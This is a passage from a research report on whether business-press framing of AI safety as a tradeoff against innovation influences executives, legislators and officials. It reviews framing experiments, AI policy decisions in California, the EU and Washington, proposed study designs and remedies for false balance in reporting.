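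A failing company gets bad press and also has good reason to change, so critical coverage and strategic change could occur together even if no executive read the articles. To address this, Bednar and his colleagues controlled for performance and several other likely causes of coverage, and looked at strategic changes that came after the articles. These steps address the simplest alternative explanations but help less with causes nobody recorded. For example, a reporter may hear from an insider that a shake-up is coming and write a critical story before the company announces it. Companies also try to influence their coverage, and one with a skilled press office may get kinder articles than a rival with identical results.

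The link was stronger in some companies than others. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reports that change was more likely at companies with independent directors, and that good stock market performance could weaken the effect of bad news. During a boom in AI shares, critical coverage might therefore have the least effect on the companies with the most influence over AI safety.

Another study, summarised by its researchers in INSEAD Knowledge, looked at corporate governance, the rules and practices by which boards oversee a company. It found that companies the media didn't cover changed their practices as much as companies it did, provided they shared directors with them. Favourable coverage led to change too. The first finding partly addresses the worry about reverse causation, because a company with no coverage can't have shaped it. But companies that share directors may also share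 investors and problems, and could be reacting to those.

Joan Enric Ricart of IESE Business School gives the example of Bayer, which bought the agrochemical firm Monsanto in 2018 and inherited lawsuits alleging that the weedkiller Roundup caused cancer. Bayer's share price collapsed. The company set aside money to settle the lawsuits and announced that it would invest €5 billion in alternatives to glyphosate, the chemical in Roundup. Ricart attributes this essentially to bad press, though he adds that not every company responds in the same way. Bayer faced thousands of plaintiffs and angry shareholders, so it would probably have set aside money for settlements even without the press coverage, though the coverage certainly made its situation more uncomfortable.

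An article that sets AI safety against innovation seldom puts anyone under this sort of pressure, because it criticises no particular company and damages no director's reputation. A report that a bank's chatbot had leaked customers' data would be a closer match, as would the Danish articles that portrayed companies with little AI as slow or threatened. If managers respond to the Danish articles as Bednar's companies did to criticism, the press may be hurrying companies into adopting AI without mentioning safety.

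### A hundred million dollars and a LinkedIn feed

Random assignment avoids reverse causation because researchers decide who reads what. In the experiment closest to this section's question, Brielmaier and three colleagues asked 200 managers to act as chief executive of an invented company with $100 million to invest (Brielmaier, 2025, *Rethinking Participation in Strategy and Innovation*). The managers saw a LinkedIn feed in which most posts were about either organic growth, meaning expansion from within, or inorganic growth, which relies on outside moves such as buying another company.

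On average, managers put $7.5 million more into whichever kind of growth dominated their feed. Among senior managers, the difference was $18.5 million. The experiment also varied whether a post came from a chief executive or a junior engineer, and how many likes and comments it had. Rank made no difference on its own, but posts by junior people with many likes were especially influential. Brielmaier suggests that this unusual combination attracts attention.

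*Who sits at the table?* (Brielmaier, Reis and Friesl, 2025), the version published in a management journal, reports an experiment with 138 participants and interviews with 18 managers. The effect was again significant, and again much stronger at senior level.

That doesn't fit well with the idea that experience protects managers. It doesn't quite contradict Wright and Goodwin, because they studied how people react to the wording of a given problem, while the feed changed which solution people had in mind. An executive might see through a loaded description of two plans and still favour the plan everyone has been posting about. The $18.5 million is a rough estimate, because the senior group is only part of a fairly small sample.

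Some of the managers may have been reasoning sensibly. If a feed is full of acquisitions, perhaps acquisitions are working well for other companies.

The result suggests that the amount of coverage an option gets may matter to executives at least as much as its wording. A manager whose feed is full of AI launches, with a post about testing once a month, could end up underfunding tests even if every post is accurate and none presents safety as a tradeoff. Participants in the experiment were choosing between two ordinary, respectable growth strategies, though, not between speed and safety. People probably shift money between such strategies more easily than they would take it away from preventing accidents.

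### Bonuses, lawsuits and full diaries

Executives have many reasons unrelated to the news to release AI products quickly. Their bonuses may depend on this year's sales, while an accident may happen after they have left. A competitor may be about to launch. Investors who paid a high price for shares expect growth, as Mills pointed out about the AI companies preparing to go public. Any of these could lead to the decision that a tradeoff headline seems to encourage.

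Such pressures can outweigh framing, as the example of the bill-paying assistant shows. A headline about delay could lead the assistant's maker to reject longer tests that were worth only a little more than they cost. But if the law also made the company pay the $900 million that an incident would cost customers and banks, the tests would save it $30 million on average and cost it $1.8 million in delay. The manager would then choose the tests under either wording.

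Framing can therefore change a close decision, but it should rarely change one where one option is strongly favored. Where companies must pay for the harm they cause, a misleading headline can do less damage. But a chief executive who will lose a large bonus if the launch is delayed may skip the tests even when journalists write favorably about them.

Lack of time can also keep people from acting on a message they have all heard, as a case study in Brielmaier's dissertation shows. He interviewed people at an engineering site in Eastern Europe, owned by a large German car-parts supplier, during its first innovation contest. The company's flyer invited staff to build the future with their ideas, and winners were promised 80% of their working time for 100 days. But the site had more projects than people. One head of department said he could perhaps spare someone for 40% of their time over 200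 days. Another doubted that inventing things was the site's job. Only 29 of the roughly 1,000 employees entered.

Several non-participants told Brielmaier that they could not combine the contest with their project work, while participants said that it gave them energy or taught them things they could use in their projects. The participants' accounts are a small example of what management scholars call "both/and" thinking, in which people treat competing goals as compatible instead of choosing one. The interviews don't show that such thinking caused anyone to take part, because most took place after people had decided, and people who have already entered a contest have good reason to say that it helps with their project work.

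As with innovation, a company can announce that safety testing comes first, and its engineers can agree, while their schedules stay full of features due next month. An executive's belief about whether safety and speed conflict matters less if nobody has time to act on it.

Frames also reach executives from inside the company. For *Framing Contests* (2008), Sarah Kaplan watched managers in one firm make strategy day by day. They disagreed about where the market was going and used highly political tactics to make their own view the dominant one. In a company like that, an article about lost innovation may mainly help managers argue for what they already want, as when a product manager who wants to launch early forwards it to the board. Researchers who later found the article in the minutes would be wrong to conclude that it had changed the product manager's mind, though it might have changed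 the mind of a director who had no firm opinion.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have given executives the same article about AI with and without the tradeoff frame, though the experiment would not be especially hard to run.

The article would report that a company had planned to test an AI assistant for four weeks but decided on ten. Everyone would read the same text, including the reasons for the decision and the cost of the delay, but the headline would vary.

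| Headline | What it treats as normal |
|---|---|
| AI assistant to launch after ten weeks of safety tests | Neither schedule |
| Longer safety tests slow AI assistant's launch by six weeks | Four weeks of tests |
| Shorter safety tests would speed AI assistant's launch by six weeks | Ten weeks of tests |

The second and third headlines both present a tradeoff. If the frame works through loss aversion, they should push managers in opposite directions. If any mention of a tradeoff makes people think about speed, both should lead to less testing than the first headline.

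After reading, each manager would take charge of an invented company with a similar product and decide how many weeks to test it. A case file would give the costs from the earlier example, $300,000 for each week of delay and $100 million for a serious incident. Managers would also learn from it that each week of testing after the fourth, up to the tenth, lowers the chance of an incident by half a percentage point, and that further weeks have no effect. Each of those six weeks saves $500,000 on average and costs $300,000, so the best answer on these figures is ten weeks. The researchers could then tell whether a headline merely influenced decisions or made them worse by moving people away from ten weeks.

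Managers seldom get such precise figures, and some would just calculate the answer from them. Half of the participants should therefore receive a file that describes the likely faults in words, without probabilities. That version has no correct answer, but it would show whether a headline has more influence when the risk is vague.

The researchers should also ask everyone how likely they think an incident is and whether safety and speed conflict in their own company. A headline might change the number of weeks by changing one of these beliefs, or without changing either. And they should let participants propose their own plans. If managers who read about a tradeoff suggested fewer alternatives, such as automating the tests, that would be direct evidence that the frame narrows the options people consider.

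If the effect were as small as in Mayiwar's study, each headline would need almost 500 readers, or about 1,500 managers in all. That should be feasible, since Mayiwar recruited nearly as many with the help of personnel departments and executive master's students. At least a third should be senior, given the LinkedIn result and Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that better-off professionals had a weaker preference for safety. The researchers should contact everyone again two weeks later with a second product to test, since the effects of the Japanese pandemic messages had disappeared by then.

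Executives making decisions for an invented company have no bonus at stake, so a second experiment would have to involve real companies. A business newsletter could randomize which headlines its subscribers receive for several months. It should randomize by company rather than by person, because colleagues forward articles to each other. The researchers would then ask the companies how many days they had tested their latest AI product before release. Such figures are noisy, and most companies would need persuading to share them, but companies shaping their own coverage could not explain a difference between the groups.

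## Do frames change what politicians and officials decide?

In experiments, wording sways politicians and officials about as much as other people. It is much less clear whether press coverage has changed any law on AI. The tradeoff frame appears in the official reasons for several recent decisions, but companies were also lobbying over them, and journalists also quote the politicians who gave those reasons.

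### Politicians and the disease problem

The best evidence on office holders comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), a study of members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One of its decision tasks was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. 41% of the politicians chose the gamble over the certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 80% did when the same options were described in terms of deaths. The figures for ordinary citizens in the three countries were 36% and 71%.

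The politicians' swing of 39 percentage points was a little larger than the citizens' 35, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since only 154 politicians took part. Israel's 29 members moved from 53% to 69%, a change too small to establish an effect in a group of that size. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives these figures and also shows that Conservatives held 54% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only a third of the Canadian sample.

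According to Sheffer and Loewen (2019), *Online Appendix for “Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior”*, half of the politicians were told to imagine an outbreak in Germany. The other half read a version closer to their work, in which the programmes were up for a vote in their own parliament's health committee, on which they sat. The choice of version made no clear difference to how many chose the gamble.

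In a study of 440 local politicians in the United States, *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) found that describing outcomes as gains or losses changed the politicians' choices. Reminding them that voters might judge the decision made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to be re-elected. An article that presents an AI bill as an election issue might therefore affect a legislator seeking re-election differently from one about to retire.

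*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from the standard theory of rational choice in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but less than other people did. Another experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, found much the same when it compared politicians with students.

In Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, the effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that this finding survived many checks. Elite samples are often small, so some real differences probably went undetected. Still, most of the evidence contradicts the claim that politicians are immune to framing.

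Linde and Vis also found that politicians seemed to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. This makes these experiments harder to apply to AI. A journalist may describe a safety rule as a loss of innovation, but a legislator whose constituents want the rule may see opposing it as a loss of votes.

### What counts as normal

Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were more likely than citizens to keep whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Legislators may therefore be particularly receptive to headlines that present having no AI law as normal. The same tendency would protect a safety law once it passed, because its opponents would then have to propose the change.

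Sheffer and colleagues also asked participants whether to extend a government loan programme that had recovered less money than planned. Officials wanted another $100 million and projected that the extension would return this money and make up the whole shortfall. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to extend the programme, compared with 71% of citizens. The researchers interpret this as a stronger tendency to throw good money after bad. But the extension was a sensible choice for anyone who believed the projection, so the politicians may simply have trusted official forecasts more. A legislator who trusts such forecasts could too easily accept a government estimate of what an AI law would cost, whether it was too high or too low.

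### Officials and economic policy

Officials prepare most of the options that politicians choose from. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed staff of the World Bank and of the British government department that then managed foreign aid. In their version of the disease problem, 12,000 people would be infected, and one treatment would save 4,000 of them for certain. The wording about lives saved didn't specify that everyone else would die, so it wasn't perfectly equivalent to the wording about deaths. Even so, the change in wording shifted the officials' choices as much as it had shifted the politicians'.

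The main evidence on economic policy is *Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015). Its 127 participants were students and professionals, and only about 6% were public officials. The three policy questions concerned bailing out a European Union country, an agreement on importing industrial materials, and opening an industry to competition at the risk of jobs.

| Participants | Decision | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses | Swing |
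|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 members of parliament | Disease | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| 1,557 citizens of the same countries | Disease | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| 2,591 aid officials | Disease | 22% | 65% | 43 points |
| 127 students and professionals | Disease | 38% | 70% | 32 points |
| The same 127 | Bailout | 25% | 65% | 40 points |
| The same 127 | Import agreement | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| The same 127 | Jobs | 22% | 48% | 26 points |

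Framing also affected the economic decisions, though its effect on two of them was smaller than on the disease problem. Expertise did not consistently reduce the effect. Framing swayed people with at least five years of university study and some work experience more than it swayed the others on the bailout (52 points against 28), but less on jobs (11 against 39). With about 60 people in each group, these differences may be mostly noise.

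Kuehnhanss and colleagues also repeated an older experiment that is closer to the choice between safety and innovation, because it sets two goals against each other. Participants chose between a policy with more inflation and more jobs and one with less inflation and fewer jobs. In the original study, 64% preferred more jobs when shown unemployment rates, and 46% did when shown employment rates. In the repeat, the figures were 53% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of 127 is too small to show that the effect is absent, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from the disease problem apply to tradeoffs between policy goals.

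### Reading evidence through a belief

Banuri and colleagues ran a second experiment that may be more relevant to AI rules. Staff read a table of results and had to say which conclusion it supported. The table was about either a skin cream or local governments that had raised the minimum wage. In the wage version, staff had to say whether the poorest people's incomes had then risen, or had fallen because the higher wage slowed business growth. The numbers were the same in both versions, but 65% answered correctly about the cream and 45% about wages.

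The table was designed to mislead anyone who read only part of it. Suppose a similar table about AI showed that 200 of 300 companies subject to a testing rule released a new product within a year, as did 100 of 120 companies not subject to it. Someone who looks only at the regulated companies will see that twice as many released a product as didn't, and may conclude that the rule is harmless. But 67% of the regulated companies released a product, compared with 83% of the others, which suggests that the rule may slow releases.

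People were more likely to misread the wage table when it contradicted their politics. Those who strongly favoured more equal incomes were about six percentage points less likely than people with neutral views to read it correctly when it showed that higher minimum wages hurt the poor. Those who strongly favoured unequal incomes were about seven points less likely to do so when it showed the opposite. If business news persuades an official that safety rules stifle innovation, that belief could affect how the official reads later studies on the subject. This is an inference, because the participants' views on inequality were probably years old and did not come from a recent article.

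At a retreat for economists from the British department, 81 people did both tasks alone, and most then discussed and repeated them in pairs. Accuracy on the tables improved by about 12%, though some of that may have come from seeing the task twice. The effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses did not shrink. Both members of each pair had read the same wording, however, so discussion might reduce the effect in a legislative committee where one member has been reading about lost jobs and another about leaked data.

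### Emails to state legislators

The only large experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI measured their interest, not their decisions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff explain on a London School of Economics blog that one story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

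In 2021, stories raised engagement from legislators' offices by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, compared with the background message. The competition frame, which presented AI as a race, drew no more engagement than the ethics frame from offices of either party.

Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, which doesn't show that a legislator would support a bill or vote for it. An opponent of regulation might click to find out what the other side was planning, and many of the clicks probably came from staff. The percentages are also relative. If 30 offices in every 1,000 had responded to the background message, a 34% increase would raise that to about 40, and the other 960 would still not have responded.

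Neither frame included the claim that making AI safer would slow it down. An email with that claim might be more or less appealing than the one about China. The experiment also ended a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most legislators had heard few arguments about AI. People who already hold firm views usually respond less to a new message.

### How AI became partisan

Some of the same legislators answered a survey that autumn and winter. In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), 129 state legislators chose between two statements. One was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks won't be too hard to address. The other was that the risks are a major concern and that innovators need to take them more seriously. Overall, 73% of the legislators chose the second statement, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

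Legislators had to choose between two statements, but neither choice meant giving up innovation for safety, since even the second was worded as if innovation would continue. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to agree that regulation would "stifle innovation", though that difference could be due to chance. The parties differed much more over how AI should be regulated. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry.

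Jacobson and colleagues studied four laws in three states and found that legislators could agree on AI while the problem was vague, but support tended to split by party when a debate turned to racial bias or a bill placed heavier duties on business. The frame changed during debate over Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor then argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously.

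The new frame seems to have helped, but the sponsor had also weakened the bill by removing a requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias. A trade association for companies that insure bail bonds had helped to draft the bill, because software that got more people released without bail threatened their business. The vote alone doesn't show how much the new frame, the weaker text and the industry's backing each helped the bill.

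Jacobson and colleagues think there are fewer opportunities for agreement now than there were then. AI developers coordinate their lobbying more, and bills contain stronger measures. Federal politicians have also given the parties clearer cues. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit. The government's AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

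### California's veto and the law that followed

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic dangers, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Newsom warned in his veto message that the bill might come "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He wrote that regulating AI would require "a delicate balance".

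His main objection, ahead of the tradeoff, was that the bill applied to models based on their size, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Someone who accepted that objection could have wanted a stricter law that covered more models.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which was also written by state senator Scott Wiener. "This legislation strikes that balance," Newsom said. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

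Governor Newsom used the language of balance both to veto one safety bill and to sign another, SB 53, so the frame can't explain why he decided differently. The bills' contents explain more of the difference. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement, and it followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had consulted after the veto. The frame may still have influenced which measures seemed moderate enough to include, in which case its effect would show in the omission of the audits rather than in the final vote.

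### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package that it said would "boost innovation". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, used the cost form of the tradeoff frame when she said that companies were "often held back by layers of rigid rules".

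The Commission also gave the more practical reason that technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, so the duties would have started before anyone knew exactly how to meet them. That argument holds even if the rules would not harm innovation once the standards exist, and it fits the evidence that unclear rules are a particular burden on business.

The European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, were not delayed and began to apply in August 2025. An article saying that Europe had put AI safety on hold would be wrong about these models, which worry safety researchers most.

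### Washington and the states

The federal government has mostly framed the tradeoff as a race. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after objections, including that it would end state protections for children and musicians.

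President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The stated reason was that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on how judges rule and how much states fear losing the money.

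On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. A week earlier, Mills had quoted Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

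The Trump administration now supports a version of outside audits, one of the measures that California had dropped from its law. This suggests that a government can keep talking about a race and still change its mind about precautions. But the accord is voluntary, so a president who believes that regulation would lose the race can sign it without contradiction. It also leaves state laws unchanged.

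### Did the press cause any of this?

No one has shown that business media's framing of AI risk as a tradeoff changed what politicians or officials decided. The closest evidence on AI is Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, which compared about five million public Twitter messages with messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public wrote more about AI, members of Congress did too. When Schiff looked at each frame separately, this pattern appeared only for AI's economic side, not for ethics or competition with other countries.

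Schiff also counted articles in The New York Times. In weeks when the newspaper published unusually many articles about AI, members of Congress posted about 13% more messages on the subject. This was an increase of less than one message, because members posted fewer than seven in an average week. More messages from Congress were also associated with about 8% more articles. Schiff tested whether articles in one week were followed by messages in the next, but the newspaper's estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

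The race frame, by contrast, grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's messages on AI in those three years, with no sign that the public or the newspaper had led the increase. Members may have picked it up from security experts or from each other. This evidence comes from tweets and the New York Times, not from legislation or the business press, but it is consistent with politicians supplying this version of the frame and journalists reporting it.

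The decisions themselves have several other plausible causes. Industry groups lobbied against SB 1047 for months. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In the United States, AI companies and their investors have put large sums into super PACs, organisations that can spend without limit on elections. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, those seeking lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who support tougher rules. A legislator might oppose an AI bill to avoid being their next target and explain the vote by saying the bill would harm innovation.

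Lobbying can also change a bill during drafting with hardly any public argument, so a researcher who relies on newspapers would miss it. Axios describes a private chat in which nine Democratic state legislators compare what lobbyists have told them. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who founded the chat, was working on his state's AI safety bill when the section on outside audits became weaker. He and his co-sponsor removed the section and saved it for another bill, partly because others in the chat feared that lobbyists would cite the weak version in other states as the most any state should require.

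Rivalry with China is harder to separate from the frame because it is both a real reason for a decision and a way of presenting one. Officials who receive intelligence briefings about Chinese AI may think delay is dangerous. If they say so in public and business journalists quote them, the coverage will match the policy even if no official reads it.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different order of events, and different changes to the text of a bill.

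| Possible cause | What should happen first | What the drafts should show |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | A rise in tradeoff articles, before officials use the argument | Changes that answer points raised in the press and nowhere else |
| Lobbying | Letters and meetings | Exemptions or phrases that match a company's proposals |
| Campaign money | Donations, or spending against a supporter of the bill | Members in close races changing sides, with little change to the text |
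| Rivalry with China | A new Chinese model or policy | Exemptions for defence or for the companies competing most directly with China |
| Politicians' own views | Speeches, followed by articles quoting them | Little change, because the sponsor or governor already held the view |

Newsom warned publicly against overregulating AI in May 2024, four months before the veto and before most of the national coverage of SB 1047. Articles from that summer may have strengthened his view, but they can't have created it. In Europe, the Commission flatly refused the chief executives' request for a pause the day after they made it, then proposed one in November. Researchers could examine what changed in those four and a half months, including the state of the technical standards, commissioners' meetings and American threats of tariffs over digital rules.

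Knowing whether coverage came before a decision isn't enough to tell whether it influenced the decision, because politicians act on the coverage they expect. A governor's staff may soften a bill in June to avoid bad headlines they expect in August. The press would then have influenced the bill before publishing anything. Interviews and internal emails could reveal this, but officials have reasons to say they followed the evidence rather than the newspapers.

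Drafts are more reliable, since nobody can rewrite them afterwards. Researchers could compare each change between versions of SB 1047, SB 53 and the AI Act amendments with companies' letters, campaigners' submissions and business articles from the preceding weeks, using the kind of software that Wetts used to trace press releases into newspapers. If a phrase appeared in a trade association's letter, then in an article and then in an amendment, the legislator might have taken it from either the article or the letter. Public records of who received the letter could sometimes show which.

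A new government term offers a cleaner test of whether officials' language influences the press. On the day of the accord, another executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* Hardly anyone had used the term for ordinary AI before then. If business newspapers start using it that way, first in articles that quote officials, researchers can measure how quickly the press adopts the government's words. The same method would not work for "stifle innovation", which officials and the press have both used for years.

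The best evidence would again come from random assignment. Schiff and Schiff showed that researchers can send different messages to thousands of legislative offices, so a follow-up could send the same briefing on a real AI bill with and without the claim that the bill trades innovation for safety. The researchers would record whether members co-sponsored the bill, proposed amendments and voted for it, rather than count clicks. They would have to tell the offices about the study afterwards and avoid misleading anyone about a bill still under debate.

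Even a real effect might not change many laws. If the claim moved five legislators in a hundred, it would not have changed the outcome of the Senate's 99–1 vote, but it could decide a bill that passes a committee by one vote. Newsom's veto was one person's decision, and an average from an experiment can't show what he would have done if he had read different newspapers.

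## Which ways of reporting reduce the distortion?

Stating plainly what most experts think can undo the effect of false balance on readers. Warning readers about false balance beforehand helps a little, and inviting extra experts from the majority side doesn't seem to help. Researchers tested these remedies on climate change and vaccines, with students and members of the public. They mainly correct readers' beliefs about what experts think. To stop a tradeoff frame from hiding an option or exaggerating a cost, a journalist has to change the story itself, and there is much less evidence about how well that works.

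### Saying where most experts stand

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on news about climate change. People who read a contrarian view gave lower estimates of how much experts agree. This happened even when they also read the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which describes what experts in general have concluded. Their estimates did not fall, and their belief in climate change sometimes rose.

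In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp suggests that some readers of balanced stories prefer the more comforting side. A manager under pressure to launch an AI product has a similar reason to prefer the expert who isn't worried. Adding a sentence about what most experts think makes that preference harder to justify, though the manager can still ignore it.

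The clearest figures come from *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017). In its first experiment, 714 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Four of the five groups first read an invented news article that presented mainstream scientists and then contrarians. Before the article, some of these people read that studies had found 97% agreement, some read a warning about false balance, and some read both.

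| What people read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| Statement of the 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Statement and warning, then article | 83.9% |

The article had lowered estimates by five points, and the statement raised them by more than that. This is partly because people who read the statement had just seen the answer. No group read the statement without the article, so the article may still have lowered estimates somewhat. Opposing comments did so even when Koehler gave people an exact count of experts. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also reports that such statements removed only some of readers' uncertainty.

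Neither the article nor the remedies clearly changed support for climate policy. An executive could likewise learn that most specialists take an AI danger seriously and still not spend more on testing. The article lowered estimates most among strong supporters of free markets. If readers of business news lean that way, they may need a remedy more than the general public does.

The benefit may also fade. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) followed Americans over four rounds of an experiment and found that accurate climate reporting lost influence over time and when people read sceptical opinion pieces. If a newspaper corrects the balance once and then returns to its old habits, the improvement probably won't last.

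An honest account of what AI researchers think will sometimes make readers less worried. For example, a reporter who quotes a pessimist about AI's overall effect should add that most AI researchers think the benefits at least roughly equal the risks. On other questions, the reporter should say that researchers disagree.

### Warnings and extra guests

Cook and colleagues' warning explained how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make scientists look divided. It brought estimates back to about the level of people who had read nothing, but added no benefit for people who also read the 97% figure.

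The warning also slightly lowered trust in the dissenting scientists. That does little harm when the dissenters are wrong about a settled question. But an economist who thinks an AI testing rule would cost too much may be right, and readers who have just been thinking about tobacco companies might dismiss the argument without considering it. A warning therefore suits disputes over established facts better than disputes over new laws.

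Television producers can also invite more guests from the side with more evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments that tested this with 887 students in Germany. The students watched a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some saw three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, and others saw five supporters and one opponent.

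The debate worsened students' views of the vaccine, and a larger majority of supporters did not reliably reduce this effect in any of the experiments, even the third, where every guest spoke. More than 80% of students in the third experiment could recall the exact number of guests on each side, so most had noticed the imbalance.

In the second and third experiments, some students read a short warning explaining false balance before the debate. The warning protected their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments, but clearly protected their general attitude only in the second. Where the warning worked, it accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how students' answers changed. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the warning was general, so viewers had to decide for themselves whether it applied.

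A direct reply to the opponent's claims worked better, accounting for about 6% to 15% of the variation in the same two experiments. This suggests that when a trade association says a testing requirement will ruin startups, a reporter should find someone who can answer that claim, such as an engineer who has run the tests, rather than quote more researchers who say that AI is dangerous.

### Pictures for police officers

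One remedy has worked on experienced decision makers, though it wasn't tested with news or AI. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013), in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, asked 60 senior police officers whether they would recommend an invented technique for identifying dangerous terror suspects. The officers judged it twice, a week apart. One time they were told that it correctly identified 91 of 100 attackers, and the other time that it missed 9 of 100.

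Only 43% of the officers who saw these figures as numbers made the same recommendation both times, compared with 90% of those who saw them as a grid of 100 circles with the missed attackers in a different colour. The grid shows both parts of the total at once, so the officers didn't have to work out that 9 missed attackers meant 91 identified ones.

A business newspaper could show the risk of an AI launch in the same way. A grid of 100 circles, five of them dark, would show a 5% chance of a serious incident if the company launched after four weeks of tests. A second grid with two dark circles would show the chance after ten weeks. This requires a reasonable estimate of the risk, which companies often lack. The police experiment also tested two descriptions of a single fact, and a grid can't show readers an option that the reporter left out.

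Other remedies depend on what the reader does. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami cite research, mostly on students, in which framing effects shrank or disappeared when people gave reasons for their choice or listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option. The causal maps that protected senior managers from framing effects in Hodgkinson's experiments work in much the same way. A company could require such a list before any decision about a launch date, regardless of what its executives had read.

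### Tests of messages about AI

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is based on the largest of these studies and the only one about AI. In three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, the FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social problems, gave 7,867 American adults either a short message about AI or no message. The messages included plain definitions of AI and a comparison of AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder. The institute then measured participants' understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm from it.

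The FrameWorks Institute recommends explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias, rather than telling stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. The advice about inevitability seems relevant when the tradeoff frame presents AI as a race in which nobody can risk slowing down. But the experiments tested messages about bias, and did not compare a story about safety versus innovation with a better version of it.

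The comparison group also read nothing, so a message could have changed people's answers by informing them or just by making them think about bias for half a minute. In a pilot study with 250 people, scores for understanding AI rose after people read a one-sentence definition, but everyone read one and answered the same questions twice, so the repetition could have raised the scores. The experiments also ended only four months after ChatGPT's release, and Americans have learned a lot about AI since then.

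### Untested advice

Vestergaard and colleagues end their study of Danish coverage with four untested suggestions. They want reporters to quote more kinds of people, including employees, customers, trade unions, lawyers and companies that have decided against AI. They had the impression that executives and enthusiastic experts dominate the coverage, though they did not count sources. The German experiments suggest that quoting more people who repeat one side's case may not help much. An employee who has watched an AI system make mistakes, however, would add something new.

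They also want reporters to check whether AI delivers what companies promise. In a survey by the business organisation Dansk Erhverv, 73% of members that used AI said it had made them more efficient, but only 27% said it had directly improved revenue or earnings. Reporters could also test predictions about safety rules by checking a year later whether the products that a rule was predicted to block had been released.

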